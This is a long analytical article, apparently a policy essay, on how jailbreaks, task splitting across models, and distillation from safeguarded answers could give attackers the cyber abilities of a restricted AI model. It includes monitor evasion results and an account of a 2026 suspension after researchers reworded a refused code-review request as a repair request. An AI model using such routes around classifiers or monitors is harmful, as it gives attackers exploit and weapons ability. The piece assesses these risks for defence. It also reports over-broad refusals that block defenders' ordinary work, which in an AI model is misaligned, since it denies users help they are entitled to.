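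These models are long out of date, and GPT-4 graded the programs instead of a security expert. The task also suited the method, since damaging a finished program is much easier than writing one. The benefit was smaller when the weak model was better. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded on 25% of the examples alone and on 31% with Claude 3 Opus, so it could already do most of what the pair could. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore argues that tests of task splitting should use tasks that weak models can't solve, because otherwise the tests can't show how much the strong model adds.

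*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on difficult hacking puzzles. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone. The researchers then let it direct several copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, each of which saw only a small job that looked like ordinary engineering. Together they solved 37% to 40%. This is better evidence that combining harmless-looking parts can give attackers abilities they didn't start with, because the weak model also did the planning. But a puzzle with a known kind of answer is much tidier than a real company's network.

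For exploits, the benefit depends on which steps the attacker can disguise. In the Firefox 147 test, Anthropic gave half marks for partial control of the processor and full marks for a working exploit. Mythos 5 reached at least partial control in 90.0% of trials and produced a working exploit in 88.4%, which is about 98% of the trials where it got that far. Opus 4.8 reached at least partial control in 68.8% of trials but produced a working exploit in only about 13% of those.

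If an attacker used Fable for everything up to partial control, but the classifiers blocked the last step and Opus 4.8 had to finish, the attack would succeed about 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 12% of the time. That is only slightly more often than with Opus 4.8 alone (8.8%). If the attacker could disguise only the last step, so that Opus 4.8 did the early work and Fable finished it, the attack would succeed about 68% of the time. Both estimates assume that each model finishes the other's work as well as its own, and that Opus 4.8's own safeguards don't block its part of the attack.

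The last step is probably the hardest to pass off as harmless, because by then the request is recognisably for an exploit. This fits Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1, in which split tasks led to an exploit only when a weaker model supplied the critical steps. For exploits, then, splitting seems to leave most of the expert's work to the attacker. Splitting works better for jobs such as mapping a network or sorting stolen files, which look like routine administration. The GTG-1002 espionage group split up such jobs in 2025 using a weaker model than Fable, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need Mythos's skill for them.

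### Detecting the parts

Brown and colleagues also tested a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, it caught nearly every attack that split a task within one conversation, but only about 20% of attacks that spread the parts over separate accounts. The spread-out attacks could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected them.

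As a remedy, the researchers propose a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model checks whether its requests belong to one attack. The researchers compared this monitor with a standard one by hiding attacks in simulated traffic.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Grouping monitor | Standard monitor |
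|---|---|---|
| 10 | Caught 81% to 87% of attacks, refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations | Caught 75%, refused 2.7% |
| 100 | Caught 66%, refused 1.5% | Caught 55%, refused 1.5% |

The improvement is modest, and the false alarms are a serious problem. Refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations means refusing about one in 68, while Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers refuse about one request in 2,000. Real traffic also contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the advantage of grouping shrank as harmless traffic grew. At these settings, a developer could use the monitor to choose accounts for closer review but could hardly let it block users automatically. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, so a stronger model might do better.

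Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, knowing fully how it worked. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt from different accounts. They concluded that someone who works very hard to disguise the parts can still hide evidence and complete some of the task.

Other tests give the attacker an easier problem than they would face in practice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains 253 harmful tasks, each of which a language model divides into about six parts. The benchmark can measure how hard the parts are to recognise, but not how many real attacks would split as easily, because its researchers designed the tasks to be easy to split.

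The defender also has an advantage, because catching one part of a split task may be enough to stop the rest. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent working through such a task typically does something harmful, such as obtaining login details, several requests before the final harm. A monitor may notice this earlier step even if it misses the overall plan.

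### Training another model on permitted answers

An attacker using distillation needs the public version only while collecting its answers. Training on those answers produces a separate model that no developer can monitor or switch off.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested whether harmless answers can pass on a harmful ability. They collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to about 5,000 questions on harmless chemistry. With these they fine-tuned open-weight models from which other people had already removed the refusals. Finally, they tested the models on eight tasks about chemical weapons and calculated

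(trained model − untrained model) / (strong model − untrained model)

This has the same form as the share of the gap that a jailbreak recovers. The strong model was a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the difference, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the weak model's own answers improved the model little or made it worse, so the strong model's answers contributed something that a similar amount of public text did not.

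Several things affected how much ability passed over:

- **The subject of the answers.** In a separate comparison, answers about making harmless organic chemicals recovered 33.7%, while answers about biology recovered 16.9% and answers about inorganic chemistry 11.2%.
- **The number of answers.** On some tasks the model kept improving up to 10,000 examples, but on others it stopped at about 500.
- **The strength of the model that gave them.** Answers from Claude 4 Opus raised Llama's share to 71.1%.

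Kaunismaa and colleagues still measured the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 71.1% figure is the share of the gap to that older model that Llama had recovered, not the gap to Claude 4 Opus. The gap to Claude 4 Opus would presumably be larger, and the recovered share smaller.

The safeguards helped only modestly. Training on harmless answers recovered 33.7%, compared with 50.9% for the harmful answers that the safeguards would normally block, so restricting an attacker to harmless answers cut the benefit by about a third. The researchers also tried an early system protected by Anthropic's classifiers. It refused 99.92% of their original questions, including many that were plainly innocent. When they switched to questions further from the forbidden subject, training Llama on the answers worked about as well as training it on an unguarded model's answers had (49.0% against 47.2%). To prevent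 this with a classifier, Anthropic would have had to block a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

Nobody tried to carry out the instructions that the trained models produced. Instead, a language model graded the instructions by comparing them with other answers. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 88% of pairs, but it detected only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. In chemistry, one wrong step can ruin the result, so the trained models may be less useful than their scores suggest.

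It is also uncertain how far the result applies to hacking. Fable answers ordinary programming questions freely, and its answers could teach another model many of the skills needed to write exploits. But the classifiers block examples close to the forbidden task, which would be the most useful for training. The experiment also tested written instructions, while developing an exploit takes many rounds of trial and correction.

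Developers have few good defences beyond the classifiers and feature restrictions that Anthropic already uses against distillation. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities and vetting users before giving them advanced scientific help. They also suggest that developers of open-weight models test how much distillation improves a model before releasing it. An attacker who needs only a few thousand ordinary answers may be hard to tell from a busy customer, so identity checks probably offer more protection than counting requests.

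### Waiting for open-weight models

An attacker who waits for open-weight models to catch up needs no access to Fable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measured this with an index that combines many tests, on which the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It also varies by subject, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

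The best estimate for hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model the institute tested, did about as well as the strongest models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute trusts the second comparison less because it rests on only a few simulations.

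The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The open-weight models' safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, and the testers repeated those requests.

If a lag of four to seven months held for every model, open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps.

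The next open-weight model did not repeat them. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its weights, as TechInformed reported. The British institute and its American counterpart, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), jointly compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models, whose safeguards the institutes had switched off.

| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
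|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| ExploitBench: overall score | Significantly higher | 32% | 24% |
| Network attack: average step reached, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so an unguarded model can now sometimes complete an attack on a small, badly defended network once it has initial access. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits, but it never completed one. In Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 reached 40% of the milestones and Mythos 5 reached 78%. If both groups scored the test similarly, Kimi K3 was worse at writing exploits than even Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback model.

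The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. That would make sense if the model had learned from the permitted answers of guarded models, which contain plenty of ordinary code but few exploits. This is only a conjecture, but if it's right, safeguards on closed models also slow the progress of open-weight models trained on those models' answers.

Developers of open-weight models can slow this catching-up, at least in biology. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked well and left other abilities intact, but that fine-tuning might undo its effect. A second AISI study, published the same day, examined whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool keeps its abilities only from people who lack a good coding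 agent.

### How close Claude Opus 5 comes

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has caught up with Mythos 5 more in some skills than in others. Anthropic calls it "almost as good as Mythos 5" at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind at exploiting them. The last column of the table shows how far Opus 5 has closed the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Lead made up |
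|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: any crash found | 80% | 79.4% | 38.5% or 61.5% | 97% to 99% |
| ExploitBench: average milestones | 10.80 | 10.14 | 5.56 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 132 | 99 | 2 | 75% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 88.4% | 52.4% | 8.8% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks with several stages | 47.0% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full control of the program | 13 targets | 4 targets | None | 31% |

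Opus 4.8 has two figures in the first row because Anthropic's system cards report different numbers. The two add up to 100%, so one may be the failure rate. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

Opus 5 came even closer to Mythos 5 in tests on simulated networks. It completed AISI's basic company network in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for Mythos 5, and the institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks. One likely reason is that these networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, which a model can use without writing a difficult exploit.

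These scores all come from tests with the safeguards off. Ordinary users of Opus 5 face nearly the same cyber classifiers as users of Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source software can therefore get most of Mythos 5's skill from Opus 5 without a jailbreak. To get an exploit, the attacker still has to bypass the classifiers, which isn't much easier on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours trying to bypass Opus 5's safeguards and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on others. Two other testing companies completed no tasks.

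### What a jailbreak adds as other models improve

If a jailbreak gives an attacker only what other models already provide, it brings the attacker no closer to the abilities of the limited-access version. For this reason, Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks would give a rediscovery of Log4Shell a zero today. A jailbreak should be compared with what the attacker can actually get without it. That includes Opus 5's ability to search source code, but not the ability it showed by scoring 52.4% on the Firefox test, as long as its classifiers keep attackers from using it.

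The same Firefox scores show how quickly a jailbreak could become less useful. With a jailbreak tax of 7.7%, a jailbroken Fable would produce a working exploit about 81.6% of the time.

| Best model the attacker can use without a jailbreak | Its score | Gain from jailbreaking Fable |
|---|---|---|
| One as good as Opus 4.8 without safeguards | 8.8% | 72.8 points |
| One as good as Opus 5 without safeguards | 52.4% | 29.2 points |
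| One as good as Mythos 5 without safeguards | 88.4% | None |

If an open-weight model reached the level in the second row, the gain would fall by 60% without any change to Fable, Mythos or the jailbreak. With a heavy jailbreak tax of 40%, the gain would almost disappear, because jailbroken Fable would score 53.0%.

On this view, the two-version arrangement mainly gives defenders time. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A broad jailbreak in the first week after a release could deprive them of most of that period, while the same jailbreak six months later might make little difference. A developer also can't justify a safeguard forever with the test results from a model's launch, because once models without safeguards can do the same work, the safeguard mostly inconveniences honest users.

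However, the limited-access models are improving too. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, had broken into a simulated company network with much stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulated networks. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

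The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company. But the task was much harder than the one Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts in the summer. Open-weight models may reach the level of Mythos 5 within months and still be well behind the newest models that developers restrict. In that case, jailbreaking the newest public version could be as useful as ever, even though jailbreaking an old one would be of little use.

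## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because, according to officials, a jailbreak of Fable could give the wrong people access to Mythos's abilities. This is the only public case of a government acting on such a belief.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members |
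| By 11 June | The hacker Pliny the Liberator claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
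| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an extra classifier |

The controls required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

### Pliny's screenshots

Pliny's evidence was screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said a wider review of recent use had found nobody getting past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

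Pliny may have posted answers from Opus 4.8 without realising it, because Fable passes blocked requests to that model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic has the records that would show which model answered Pliny, and no outsider seems to have checked them or graded the answers Pliny posted.

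Even if Fable wrote every answer, the screenshots are weak evidence that the jailbreak gave it the limited-access version's abilities. Fable's classifiers don't cover psychological manipulation, so an answer on that subject shows only that the model's own refusals failed. The cybersecurity answers are more relevant, but they would count as evidence only if they helped an attacker more than Opus 4.8 could, which is hard to judge from a screenshot.

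### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, has not published its researchers' report. It has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Most of what is known about the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She believes she was the only outside expert who had read it when she wrote about it.

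Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable refused. They asked instead for the code to be repaired, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

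*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws. Moussouris doesn't count this as a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help. But Fable had refused to review the same code, so the request to fix it got something past a safeguard. It was therefore a jailbreak by the definition used here, even if the safeguard was blocking something harmless.

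Anthropic's description of the findings changed during the month. Its 12 June statement mentioned "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but no exploit. On 30 June the company said that Fable had identified a number of vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. That code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris describes, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

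### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic repeated Amazon's tasks on other models. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit. These results come only from Anthropic's own testing, and the company had a strong interest in the outcome. Its announcement doesn't include the number of attempts each model needed.

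Independent experts found the claim plausible. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn reports that the letter argues several other models could review code in much the same way. However, Moussouris noted that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. The letter also says that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons. That is fair for finding flaws, but the claim about weapons is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 produced working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

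If Anthropic's results are right, even Haiku 4.5 can do Amazon's exploit task, so Mythos, Opus 4.8 and a jailbroken Fable would presumably all score the same on it. Success on the task therefore doesn't show that the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

An official could reasonably reply that the technique matters more than the demonstration. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, but given the same request, Fable might have found flaws in other software that weaker models would miss. Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule this out, because it used Amazon's tasks.

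Judging roughly by the OSS-Fuzz test, an attacker searching for flaws might have gained about 20 to 40 percentage points over Opus 4.8 if the technique had worked on any code without reducing the model's skill. The size of the gain depends on which of Anthropic's two figures for Opus 4.8 is correct. Either gain would be a real advantage, but only half or less of Mythos's lead of roughly 80 points in writing Firefox exploits.

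### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the formal reason in a letter to Anthropic on 12 June. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NewsTimes (2026).

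An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Others doubted that it applied, because customers normally use AI models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access.

The public argument about the jailbreak came mostly from David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and formerly the White House's AI chief. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. He would be right if the bypass had unlocked most of Mythos's abilities, but he gave no evidence that it had.

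Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this objection during three calls with officials on 12 June, arguing that a specific bypass is less dangerous than a broad jailbreak that removes all the safeguards. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the officials were not persuaded. A White House official said they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

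The agency's assessment is not public. It may have confirmed only that Fable did what Amazon said, which Anthropic doesn't dispute, or it may have covered something broader. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who said that Amazon's report showed access to portions of Mythos that threatened national security, and that at least five other companies had called officials. None of those companies' evidence is public either. Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

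The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to respond. Officials told POLITICO they begged the company for hours to work with them. People close to Anthropic say the government gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat. Sacks says Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix the problem.

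Officials may have had another reason that did not involve a jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. But *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports a threat of export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign entity's access to Mythos. The White House linked the entity to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic described it as a global telecom company and said Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat.

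The controls fit this second concern better than the first. A jailbreak of Fable would be just as useful to an American criminal, whom the controls didn't cover, and Mythos's vetted users don't need a jailbreak. Still, officials in a hurry may have used the quickest legal power available. They had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, which would have stopped American attackers too.

Some critics suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns had prompted the controls, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute.

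On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evidence. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), also asked whether the ability that worried the department was unique to one model or already present in others, including open-weight models, which bears directly on uplift.

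Officials were arguably right to act on thin evidence. They had about a day to judge a report about a model whose maker had warned of the danger, and they could restore access later. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi denies there was a jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

The suspension deprived defenders of Mythos as well. Anthropic also argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. That is a persuasive objection to a general rule, because every hosted model tested so far has had narrow jailbreaks, but it is less persuasive against a pause of a few days to measure the extent of this jailbreak.

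### The case against the five premises

| Premise | What the public evidence from June establishes |
|---|---|
| 1. The public version holds the ability | True, but because of the identical weights, not because of Amazon's test |
| 2. An attacker can bypass the safeguards | Shown for one kind of request |
| 3. The bypass covers enough dangerous tasks | Not shown |
| 4. The model's skill survives | Never tested on a task hard enough to tell |
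| 5. The attacker keeps access long enough | Never tested |

Amazon's researchers and Anthropic agree that the second premise held for this request. They may disagree about whether the request was dangerous. Anthropic says the request fell within the safety margin.

The government's public case is weakest on the third premise. The known results are flaws found in code that the researchers supplied and one simple exploit. Nothing public shows Fable writing ransomware, breaking into a network or writing an exploit that Opus 4.8 could not. Kahn also concludes that the technique didn't unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into an attack on its own.

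The fourth premise may well have been true. The request was in plain language, and jailbreaks that leave a question readable usually reduce a strong model's skill only slightly. But success at a task that Haiku 4.5 can do doesn't show that Fable kept its skill, because Fable could lose much of it and still succeed.

The fifth premise is also easier to believe for this technique than for most. A request to repair code looks like the everyday work of millions of programmers, so Anthropic's monitoring would have been unlikely to single out an attacker. But the technique was available to the public for about three days, and there is no public evidence that a criminal used it.

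A more informative test would have applied the same technique to tasks on which Mythos clearly beats Opus 4.8, such as the Firefox exploits, and counted how many Fable completed. Amazon's researchers were in a good position to run this test because, according to Moussouris, they had already tried their requests on all three models. If they ran it, the results are not public.

### The repair and the return of Fable

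Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained another classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

Tom's Hardware pointed out that Fable can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but the classifier now sends the request elsewhere. The classifier doesn't change the model's abilities, so the repair doesn't affect the first premise.

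The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If that is right, the classifier does little to hinder an attacker with code like Amazon's, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. It would be more useful on harder code, where Fable might find flaws that Opus 4.8 misses. Anthropic may have added it for that reason, or because the government wanted the reported technique blocked.

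Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and in July she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that block them. The extra false alarms support her prediction, but Anthropic gave no figure, so nobody outside the company can tell how much worse the model became.

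The government restored access in two steps. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a group of organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. When Lutnick withdrew the controls four days later, he cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models and said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear what had changed officials' minds. The new classifier seems the most likely reason, but Lutnick's statement doesn't mention it.

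Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not seem to have published this judgment. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the judgment is awkward for the government, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls when the earlier safeguards were in place.

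As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to test before release. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the fixes. Officials could then check the extent of a reported jailbreak before deciding how to respond. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the government first, which could affect other companies too.

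### Jailbreaks reported since

No universal jailbreak of Fable's cyber safeguards seems to have become public since the suspension, and as of September Anthropic knew of no critical-severity one. Less severe jailbreaks could still exist.

Outside tests suggest the same. Trajectory Labs got exploits from its sessions with Fable 5.1 only when a weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Franco's automated attacks rarely got harmful cybersecurity answers from either Fable model. Both sets of tests went further than the Amazon report by including requests for exploits, but neither shows Fable by itself completing an attack that needs Mythos's skill.

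Fable 5.1 allows the source-code searches that Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked for them directly, so part of what Amazon reported is no longer a bypass. Because Opus 5 already allowed these searches, continuing to block them in Fable would have denied attackers very little, while depriving defenders of a tool they use every day.

Outsiders have published attacks only on versions before Fable 5.2, so those attacks don't test Anthropic's claim that the newest safeguards are as robust as the earlier ones.
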